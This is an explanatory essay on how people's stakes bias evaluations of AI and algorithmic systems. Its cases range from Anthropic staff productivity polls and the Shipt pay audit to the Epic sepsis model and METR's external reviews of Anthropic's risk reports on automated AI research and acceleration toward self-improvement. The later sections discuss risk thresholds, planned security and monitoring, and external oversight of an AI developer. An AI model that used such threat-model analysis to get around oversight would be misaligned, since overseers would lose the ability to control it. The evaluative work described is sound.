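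METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than individual staff. Managers see what the tools cost and what a whole team produces, but those who chose the tools have a stake in their success.

### The polls at Anthropic

Anthropic's employees have a larger stake than most because they use the company's models and depend on its success. METR reviewed the company's internal research in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls and interviews that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes 12 as the upper limit of their estimates, not the average. It also reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and individual gains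 don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

An example shows why the second reason matters. Suppose half the time a project takes is work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half is waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. The project then takes 1/2 × 1/12 + 1/2, or about 54%, of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate could therefore be consistent with the staff's answer, and the gap between 12 and 2 doesn't tell us how much the staff exaggerated.

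A few very large answers may also have raised the average. A forum post by wunan describes an earlier Anthropic poll in which the median gain was 2x but the mean was above 3x. Outsiders have also had trouble interpreting other Anthropic figures. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research complains that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold gain from its Mythos model while saying almost nothing publicly about the survey behind it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, partly because of its small sample.

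The trend might be more informative than any single figure, because if staff always exaggerated by the same factor, that factor would cancel out. The Indian Express reports that the October figure was double what staff had said a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. But different people may have answered each time. Staff also probably take on more tasks that they would never have done by hand as AI improves, which would raise the speed they report more than it raises the value of their work. METR hopes to repeat its own survey with the same people, which would solve the first problem.

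One alternative to asking staff is to measure their output. Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's figure that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. On standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher can do, but only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa wrote this for METR, but it is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote about 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though the difference could be due to chance, and they still took longer than without AI. Kwa's method doesn't depend on employees' judgement, but it still relies on the company's own account.

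Anthropic's leaders also seem uncertain about the size of the gain. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in response to METR's findings that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

### Why the estimates come out high

In METR's first trial, the economists had less at stake than the programmers but predicted a much larger time saving from AI. They were mostly academics and PhD students with no tool of their own to defend, and METR offered to pay them for accuracy. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, predicted almost the same saving as the economists. This suggests that a personal stake isn't the main reason people overestimate AI's help. The groups differed in much more than their stakes, however, and the experts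 had only a description of the study to go on. Still, the result shows that people can greatly overestimate AI's help without having anything to gain from doing so.

General enthusiasm about AI could explain this better. In early 2025, published studies and benchmark scores mostly pointed to large gains, and all three groups seem to have expected the same. The programmers' estimate after the study was close to their forecast, so they may have kept their expectation instead of making a new estimate. METR couldn't blind them, because programmers know whether they are using AI.

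These expectations have more influence because the question is hard to answer. METR (2026) notes that it is hard to estimate how long a task would take without AI, even with full knowledge of the task. In its test, an AI model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of those by METR staff, most of whom were judging their own work. An error of that size could turn a true twofold gain into a reported sixfold gain, or into a reported loss. But difficulty alone would produce errors in both directions, so something else must make people guess too high.

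A larger stake, like the one staff have at Anthropic, may well add to the error, but none of these studies isolates its effect. METR would like to run its survey inside AI companies, which would change the stake while keeping the wording the same, although the tasks and available models would also differ.

Some large surveys outside programming have no measurements to compare them with. The newsletter Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of daily AI users reported being more productive than their peers, and suggests that some of this may be an illusion. The Hawaii scribe pilot had both surveys and time logs, but they weren't directly comparable. The only study METR knew of with survey and field-experiment results for the same people on the same measure was its own trial of 16 programmers.

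## What affected workers see and how their stake colours it

The programmers in METR's trials mostly liked AI, and many could choose when to use it. Other workers have no such choice, because software sets their pay, assigns their tasks or may replace them. Some judge it harshly, as we might expect. But a worker who depends on an employer may keep quiet about the software's faults, and one whose pay has risen has little reason to complain. Workers' judgments can therefore be too harsh or too favourable, depending partly on who is asking.

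Workers also have evidence that outsiders can't get by testing the public version of an app. Delivery workers for DoorDash, for example, worked out that the company was using customers' tips to cover the pay it had guaranteed, and a class-action lawsuit followed. The most thorough investigation of this kind concerns Shipt, another delivery company.

### The Shipt pay audit

Until early 2020, Target's grocery delivery company Shipt paid workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the price of the goods, so they could check their own pay. It then began moving them to a secret formula, which it said would better reflect the effort each order took. Many workers complained that they were earning less. According to Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), Shipt dismissed the complaints and said average base pay was steady overall and slightly higher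 in some markets.

One worker wrote on Twitter that they were down $80 after a week. Even if that was true, the pay formula may not have caused the drop, since a week's income also depends on how many orders someone takes and how large they are. A fair test had to compare what the two formulas would pay for the same order.

Organisers began by asking workers for screenshots of their pay histories and typing the figures into a spreadsheet, which took many hours. Dan Calacci, a PhD student at MIT, then built a text-message bot to automate this. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how workers texted their screenshots and the software extracted the price of the goods, the pay, the tip and the date. The bot could then tell workers how much they would have earned under the old formula.

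By October 2020 the bot had collected 5,684 orders from 201 workers. Calacci and Pentland removed orders with inconsistent figures, very large orders, and workers with fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The app didn't show which formula had set the pay for an order, so they calculated:

old pay = $5 + 0.075 × price of goods

They classed an order as paid under the old formula if the actual pay matched this figure, and under the new one if it didn't. For example, one worker received $14.00 under the new formula for delivering $187.55 of groceries. Under the old formula, the worker would have received $19.07, which is $5.07 more.

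Across the 3,119 orders under the new formula, the average worker earned $0.57 more per order than the old formula would have paid. Calacci and Pentland describe this as an 8% rise, which is presumably an average of individual workers' percentage changes, since $0.57 is closer to 4% of a typical $13 order. But about 41% of workers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of these lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week, which random variation between orders wouldn't explain. The researchers couldn't discover why, and found no pattern by state.

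Shipt's statement about averages and the workers' complaints could therefore both be true. An evaluator would have missed the pay cuts by looking only at the company's average, or the rises by interviewing only the people complaining.

### How far the workers' stake affected the audit

Anger at Shipt could easily affect which workers sent in screenshots, though it could hardly change the pay shown on them. Organisers recruited participants through worker forums as part of a campaign, and people who had lost money had more reason to join. The 140 workers were also a tiny part of a workforce of about 200,000. If they had been a random sample, the 41% would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. But they were volunteers, so the true share for the whole workforce, which Shipt could calculate from its records, was probably lower. Still, average pay rose even among the volunteers,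 so they can't all have had a grievance.

The software also sometimes dropped a digit, turning $16 into $6. This error would make an old-formula order look like a new-formula order with a large pay cut. The researchers' checks should have caught many of these errors, though perhaps not all.

The researchers' estimates of hourly pay are much rougher. They counted all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day as work, including breaks and any deliveries for other companies, which makes hourly pay look too low. They also left out fuel costs and the time spent on the first order, which makes it look too high. By this measure, 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. That claim is more striking than the one about pay per order, but the evidence for it is weaker.

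The campaign's stake is easiest to see in how it presented the results. Coworker.org, which supports workers' campaigns, acknowledged in its text that average pay had risen slightly. But its headline reported a finding about 41% of the volunteers as if it applied to 40% of all workers, and the text said that Shipt appeared to have cut the pay of "2 in 5 workers". The calculation was sound, but it covered only workers who had sent screenshots, so it couldn't support a claim about the rest.

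Calacci and Pentland had no pay at stake, but they weren't fully independent. Organisers helped them choose the research questions, and in their paper they call for solidarity between researchers and workers. They still published the finding that average pay rose, though it didn't help the campaign.

### Audits led by users and workers

The Shipt audit belongs to a wider movement to let people affected by a system investigate it. Shen and colleagues (2021) named part of this movement in *Everyday algorithm auditing*. They collected 15 cases in which ordinary users had noticed and investigated harmful behaviour by software, and closely studied four that involved image cropping and online ratings. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives two reasons why experts miss such problems. They may lack the cultural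 knowledge to recognise a harm, and some faults appear only when people use a system in ways the experts didn't anticipate. Standpoint theorists make a similar claim about people subject to an institution.

Noticing a fault doesn't show how common it is. Michelle Lam and colleagues (2022) tried to address this with what they called end-user audits. Each participant rated a few online comments for toxicity, and software used those ratings to predict how they would rate thousands more. The participant could then see where a commercial toxicity filter's ratings differed from theirs and write a report. The 17 participants, none of them technical experts, found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received little attention, such as the filter blocking slurs reclaimed by minority groups. *MonitrLLM* (2026) credits this work with showing that a community can lead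 a large investigation if it has the right tools.

An end-user audit measures how often the system disagrees with the user. If a participant is unusually sensitive to one kind of comment, the audit software will extend her view to thousands of cases. The result can show how the filter treats people like her, but not how often it is wrong.

Ride-hailing drivers have since produced much larger datasets than Shipt's workers did. For *FairFare* (2025), 45 drivers working with a Colorado union shared records of more than 76,000 trips, which researchers used to estimate how much of each fare the platform kept. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and pay from trip to trip, the drivers' pay fell, Uber's share of fares rose, and drivers spent more time waiting for work.

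The Uber study has far more data than the Shipt audit, but it is harder to say what caused the change. The Shipt researchers knew the old formula and could apply it to each new order. But a comparison of Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing also picks up anything else that changed over the period, such as the number of drivers competing for passengers. Both ride-hailing studies also relied on volunteers, so the drivers may not be typical, even with data on millions of trips.

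Audits of generative AI by users are newer, and most of the evidence concerns whether the auditing tools are useful. Researchers spent several weeks testing WeAudit, a website where people examine AI-generated images and discuss what they find. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), WeAudit's users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and AI developers thought they could act on the reports. But no fixed group of users can cover everything that someone might ask an image generator for, and having to invent harmful requests is a burden.

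Users may also fail to notice some harms. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that audits by users mostly find harms that people feel and can report, and can miss those that develop as people interact with a personalised system. For example, a user whom a chatbot has gradually talked into a bad decision may not realise there is anything to report. The auditors also may not be the people affected. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes teachers in Hawai'i helping to design auditing tools for their own community, notes that companies tend to recruit user auditors from crowdworking websites.

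### What an AI label does to professional ratings

Workers' stake in the outcome can bias their ratings of quality more easily than it can bias pay records. The clearest way to test for this bias is to show professionals the same work with different labels, so that any difference in their ratings must come from the label.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but emergency and internal medicine doctors, who read fewer X-rays, didn't. We would expect this if people resist AI that threatens their own work, since AI that reads X-rays threatens radiologists most. But radiologists also know more about the task, so the experiment can't show whether expertise or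 fear of replacement explains their lower ratings. Bad advice lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy about as much with the AI label as without it.

A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, again found that the label hardly changed the ratings of doctors who weren't specialists in the task. These doctors saw only correct advice, whereas the earlier participants had seen some wrong advice. The researchers suggest that this could also explain part of the difference, because people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's.

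Translators have at least as much reason to worry as radiologists do. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) asked 60 translation students to rate and edit two translations, one labelled as human and the other as AI. The labels were correct for half of the students and swapped for the other half. Translations labelled as AI scored an average of 12.35 out of 15, compared with 13.67 for those labelled as human, and students edited the AI-labelled ones more heavily. These were trainees working on only two texts, so experienced translators may not react as strongly.

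People with no career at stake penalise AI too. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, who enjoyed the same creative writing less when they believed AI was involved. The researchers tried several ways of presenting the AI more favourably, and none reliably reduced the effect. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people comparing literary passages by humans and AI chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when it was labelled as human. Thirteen AI models, which have no jobs at risk, also favoured passages labelled as human.

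These experiments can't show how much of a translator's or radiologist's penalty is due to self-interest, because none of them compared people with the same expertise but different amounts to lose.

### Guessing the source

Studies without labels can also seem to show bias where there may be none. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, gave 43 licensed Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists pairs of answers to readers' letters. In each pair, an expert had written one answer for a newspaper and GPT-4 had written the other. The clinicians rated both answers without being told the source, then guessed the source of each. They were right 45% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

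They gave the AI's answers significantly higher scores on two of three measures of empathy, and similar scores on scientific quality. But they strongly favoured whatever they believed an expert had written:

| Rating out of 5 | Really by AI | Really by an expert | Believed to be by AI | Believed to be by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

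Franke Föyen and colleagues read this as a bias towards human experts, but clinicians who disliked an answer may equally have concluded that AI wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, warns that people's ratings of a work and their guesses about its source will be linked whichever question comes first. The clinicians clearly associated good advice with human authors, but because nobody assigned labels at random, the study can't show that believing an answer came from AI lowered its rating.

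The AI's success in the blind ratings also calls for some caution. The study had planned for at least 64 clinicians, and one columnist had written four of the six expert answers. GPT-4 may therefore have outdone that columnist's writing style rather than psychologists in general.

### Trained writers judging blind

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested a profession with an obvious stake. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, and had AI models do the same. The writers then compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which, and never judged their own. A writer in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a novel-length manuscript, while the same amount of raw AI text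 cost a median of $81 before the editing needed to make it publishable.

In the first round the models worked from instructions and sample passages. The writers chose the human work in 82.7% of cases, according to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). In the second round the researchers used versions of GPT-4o that they had trained further on each author's books. The writers then chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for how well it matched the author's style.

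The writers had reason to prefer human writing, but when they couldn't recognise the AI's work, they often judged it better than their peers' work. This is encouraging evidence that their stake hadn't biased their standards so much that AI writing could never meet them.

The first round is harder to interpret, because removing the label may not have hidden the source. An AI detection program identified 97% of the AI passages in that round but only 3% of those in the second. In the first round, the more likely the program rated a passage to be AI-written, the less the writers liked it. They may have disliked bad writing, since the passages contained more clichés. But clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between the program's scores and the writers' preferences, so the writers may also have recognised the AI and marked it down.

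Comparing the writers with other readers doesn't settle this either. The study also included 516 college-educated members of the public, who chose the second-round AI passages 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. They had less at stake than the writers but also less training. The writers agreed with one another far more than these readers did, which could reflect shared expertise or a shared prejudice.

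No group in the study saw labelled passages, so the study doesn't show how much the writers would have changed their answers if they had known the source. The closest evidence comes from Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews with 21 of the writers a few weeks later, after the writers were told that they had preferred AI writing. Many lost confidence in their own taste. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and some came to think the purpose of writing lay more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the result.

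The writers probably did change their standards to some extent once they learned that the AI had written the passages they preferred. But a reader can reasonably care whether a person meant what she is reading. The blind comparison tested only which passage was better written, not whether publishers should replace novelists, so a writer can consistently prefer the AI's paragraph and oppose its use.

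### Surveys of nurses and teachers

Surveys reach many more workers than audits do, but their results depend heavily on the wording and who is asking. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Sixty per cent disagreed that they trusted their employer to implement AI "with patient safety as the first priority". Even a nurse who thinks her hospital cares about safety would disagree if she thought it put its budget first. The answers measure trust in employers and are weak evidence of how well any AI system works.

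The union also asked a more factual question. Among nurses whose hospitals used software to estimate how much care each patient needed, about two-thirds said its estimates didn't match their own. That is a good reason to examine the software, but it doesn't show whose estimates were right. The nurses also had a stake in the estimates, because a lower one can mean fewer staff on the next shift.

A 2025 survey of 2,232 American public school teachers by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation had much more favourable results. Teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them nearly six hours a week. These teachers had mostly chosen to use AI, whereas hospitals had generally imposed the software on the nurses. Nobody timed the teachers' work, so their estimates could be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that they had saved time when they hadn't.

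A sponsor's interest can affect whom it surveys, what it asks and what it publishes, even if respondents answer truthfully. A union surveying its own members will probably hear more from those who are angry. An employer may hear less criticism than there is, especially if staff doubt that their answers are anonymous. One Shipt worker alleged that the company had removed critics from the online groups it controlled, and anyone who believed that would hesitate to answer a company survey frankly. A survey by either a union or an employer deserves more weight when the result is inconvenient for its sponsor.

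Neither survey compared workers' answers with an independent measurement of the same thing. The Shipt audit nearly did, since it had the pay records of workers who were complaining about their pay. But the bot didn't ask workers how much they thought they had lost before telling them the actual figure. Adding that question would have shown whether those who were angriest at the company also exaggerated their losses the most.

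### Reporting a failure and judging a system

A nurse who says that an alert failed to warn her about a patient with sepsis is reporting a fact, which the hospital can check against the alert log and the patient's record. If she adds that the hospital should get rid of the alert, she is weighing that fact against many others. Her stake matters much more to this second claim, because the hospital has no log to check it against.

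Suppose nurses on one ward correctly report that the alert missed three patients last month. If it also caught 27 others hours before the staff would have, removing it could do serious harm. If the nurses would have spotted all 27 anyway, and the alert also gave 500 false alarms, they may be right to want it gone. No single nurse sees all these numbers, but an outside evaluator could collect them without knowing much about the ward.

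A stake can still affect reports, mainly by influencing which ones people make. A nurse who fears that the software will replace her may record every miss, while one who fears her manager may record none. Even if every report is true, the total would be a poor estimate of how often the alert fails. Evaluators would do better to use the reports to learn what kind of failure to look for, then check a random sample of patients to see how common it is. It could also help to ask a community's members to describe when an AI system worked for them as well as when it failed, as MonitrLLM does. Where staff have no protection if they speak to an evaluator, the evaluator can infer very little from a lack of reports.

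Even with complete data, people would have to decide whose gains and losses matter most. Shipt's new formula raised average pay but cut the pay of many individuals, and no audit can show whether that was fair. The workers have a strong claim to be heard on this because their pay changed. But those who lost money would probably judge the formula differently from those who gained, and those who gained had little reason to join the campaign.

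## Developers' own reports compared with outside reviews

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked a sepsis alert used in hundreds of American hospitals against patients' records and found that it performed much worse than its developer had told customers. In other cases an outside reviewer has accepted a developer's conclusion but not the evidence for it, and this kind of disagreement is easy to mistake for an endorsement.

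### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve patients' chances of survival. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, offers a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the original version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

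Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's university hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set to go off at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
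| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Most of the patients it caught, all but 183, were already getting timely antibiotics, so the alert was of little use for them.

Epic replied that the analysis was hypothetical, because hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. This is a reasonable point about the false alarms, since a hospital can reduce them by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more cases. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which already takes every possible threshold into account.

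### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Epic defined sepsis by the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing, while Wong and colleagues at Michigan mostly used clinical signs such as failing organs. Wong and colleagues also ignored any score the model produced after sepsis had begun. When they included scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic reported.

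Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score during a patient's stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing. It had probably learned to recognise patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

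The timing of the scores could account for most of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The patients, years and local treatment practices also differed, and a study at one hospital can't separate these effects. Epic may have reported its results honestly, but I think Wong and colleagues chose the more useful test, because a nurse needs the alert before anyone has noticed the infection.

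Even an inaccurate alert can help if it makes staff act sooner. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland, in which doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic alert for only some patients. Those patients typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. No one could have predicted this from Epic's AUC or Michigan's, because the benefit depends on what staff do with an alert.

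Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Both changes addressed weaknesses that outsiders had criticised. They also mean the product no longer has a single accuracy figure, so a hospital has to test the version it trained.

### METR and the survey of 16 employees

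Anthropic publishes risk reports, which estimate how likely its AI models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and included a section on AI taking over research and development. If a model could do AI researchers' jobs, more dangerous models might follow faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe was very low.

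Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

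Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds. But one never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR saw only summaries of these follow-ups and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four people misread the question, two in each direction. If the company checks only the worrying answers, it corrects the two mistakes that make the model look more dangerous and keeps the two that make it look safer. Without the follow-ups, the four mistakes would have cancelled out.

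The answer options were also too coarse. The most reassuring was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%. The wording may have influenced people too, since the survey introduced the key question as one about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". And METR doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because the programmers in its first trial had not.

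METR's most important objection was that AI could make research much faster without replacing researchers, so even a perfect survey about replacement would not have ruled out such a speedup. For example, people could choose the direction while AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

### A wrong conclusion and a poorly supported one

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this partly on its own tests of the model and partly on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shown METR unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR found this evidence useful rather than sufficient.

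METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the support for it, whereas Wong and colleagues disputed Epic's result. A headline saying that an independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic would be true, but it would mislead most readers about the quality of the report.

Weak evidence is a problem even when the conclusion is true, because the company will use similar methods on its next model. Suppose a survey like this has a 90% chance of giving a reassuring result if a model is safe, and a 70% chance if it is dangerous. A reassuring result then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so anyone who was worried before the survey should still be worried.

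The months of public use that helped convince METR came after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so that evidence couldn't have informed the decision to release it and would have come too late if the model had been dangerous.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements before publishing its review, and Anthropic responded. METR expected the company to correct the count and to add the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the question. METR therefore wrote a second version of the review that dropped those two complaints but kept the ones about the survey's coarse answers and the gap in the argument.

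### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its next report, from August 2026, Anthropic had to say how much AI was speeding up its research. The company had set an early-warning threshold of two years of progress in one with AI's help, and it planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published report with the private version METR read. In public, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors.

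The company's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both versions can be accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public version couldn't tell whether the figure was closer to 1.97 or 1.2. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL, a Utah news outlet, quotes METR as finding that the public report "overall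 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

This comparison is unusual because it shows what the company wrote for two different audiences. Anthropic's researchers seem to have judged the pace fairly well, and they were candid about their doubts in the private report. The distortion arose when the company chose what to publish. Better judgement inside the company wouldn't have fixed that, but a reviewer who could read both versions pointed it out.

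Anthropic's interests could have biased the figure in either direction. Reporting a figure of two or more would have meant admitting it had reached its own threshold. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would presumably welcome faster progress. The understatement fits the first motive, but it doesn't prove that either motive influenced the figure.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

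A reviewer who sees only a company's report can check its argument but has to trust its facts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report this way for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

METR had much more direct access to the evidence when it investigated Anthropic's rate of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

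METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor was nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

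That interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred method. The result also depends on which method one chooses:

| Way of reading the scores | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Range of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other companies is the misleading one.

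The philosopher Toby Ord has another objection, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest she has seen. Anthropic trained its Mythos model on a much larger scale than earlier ones, and larger training runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, which makes the trend look faster. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If eight of the 29 points came from the jump, the underlying rate would be 21, or 1.4 times the earlier one, which matches Ord's figure.

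dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the scores quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. So the scores alone support some acceleration much better than they support a doubling. On the other hand, Rodriguez reports that almost all of METR's own variations came out close to two. She also mentions an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who checked the result against public data in the hope of casting doubt on it and came away convinced.

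The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, partly because the change began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Anthropic's staff also reported large gains in interviews and surveys. METR found these reports consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but hard to interpret.

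### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research answered Ord's objection by pointing out that the benchmark scores were just the main part of the analysis that Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its general conclusions about risk.

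METR had written about 100 pages, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the material Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning shortages of computing power, data or ideas that might slow progress. METR says it saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but that its view changed several times as it learned more. Without the analysis, nobody else can tell whether METR's final view is right.

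In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

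The safety argument is plausible, because a list of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to speed it up. But Anthropic would remove much the same material for commercial reasons, so an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed. The redactions don't seem to have hidden evidence against METR's finding. According to Rodriguez, METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

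The conclusion of METR's assessment, like that of Anthropic's February report, may well be right, but the published evidence isn't enough to establish it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Readers have more reason to trust METR than a company reporting on itself, because METR doesn't sell the models. But the staff who worked on the assessment didn't all agree, and readers can't tell who had the better argument.

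### Cases where insiders were closer or stricter

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that the Mythos model made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while Anthropic put the figure at 1.5 or more in September. After METR's assessment, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

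If METR is right, Anthropic was closer to the truth than Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider who had nothing to gain from a high figure. This is probably because Anthropic also knew the scores of three stronger models that it hadn't released. Scores for the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with little change in the trend. Greenblatt may still have been right about productivity. Redwood Research interpreted the fourfold claim as meaning that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, and progress could double without that being true.

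Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that outside evaluators can also overrate AI systems. METR's best-known chart shows the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the chart with figures the two companies have released on how AI performs in their own work. The models completed much shorter tasks there than the chart suggests. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

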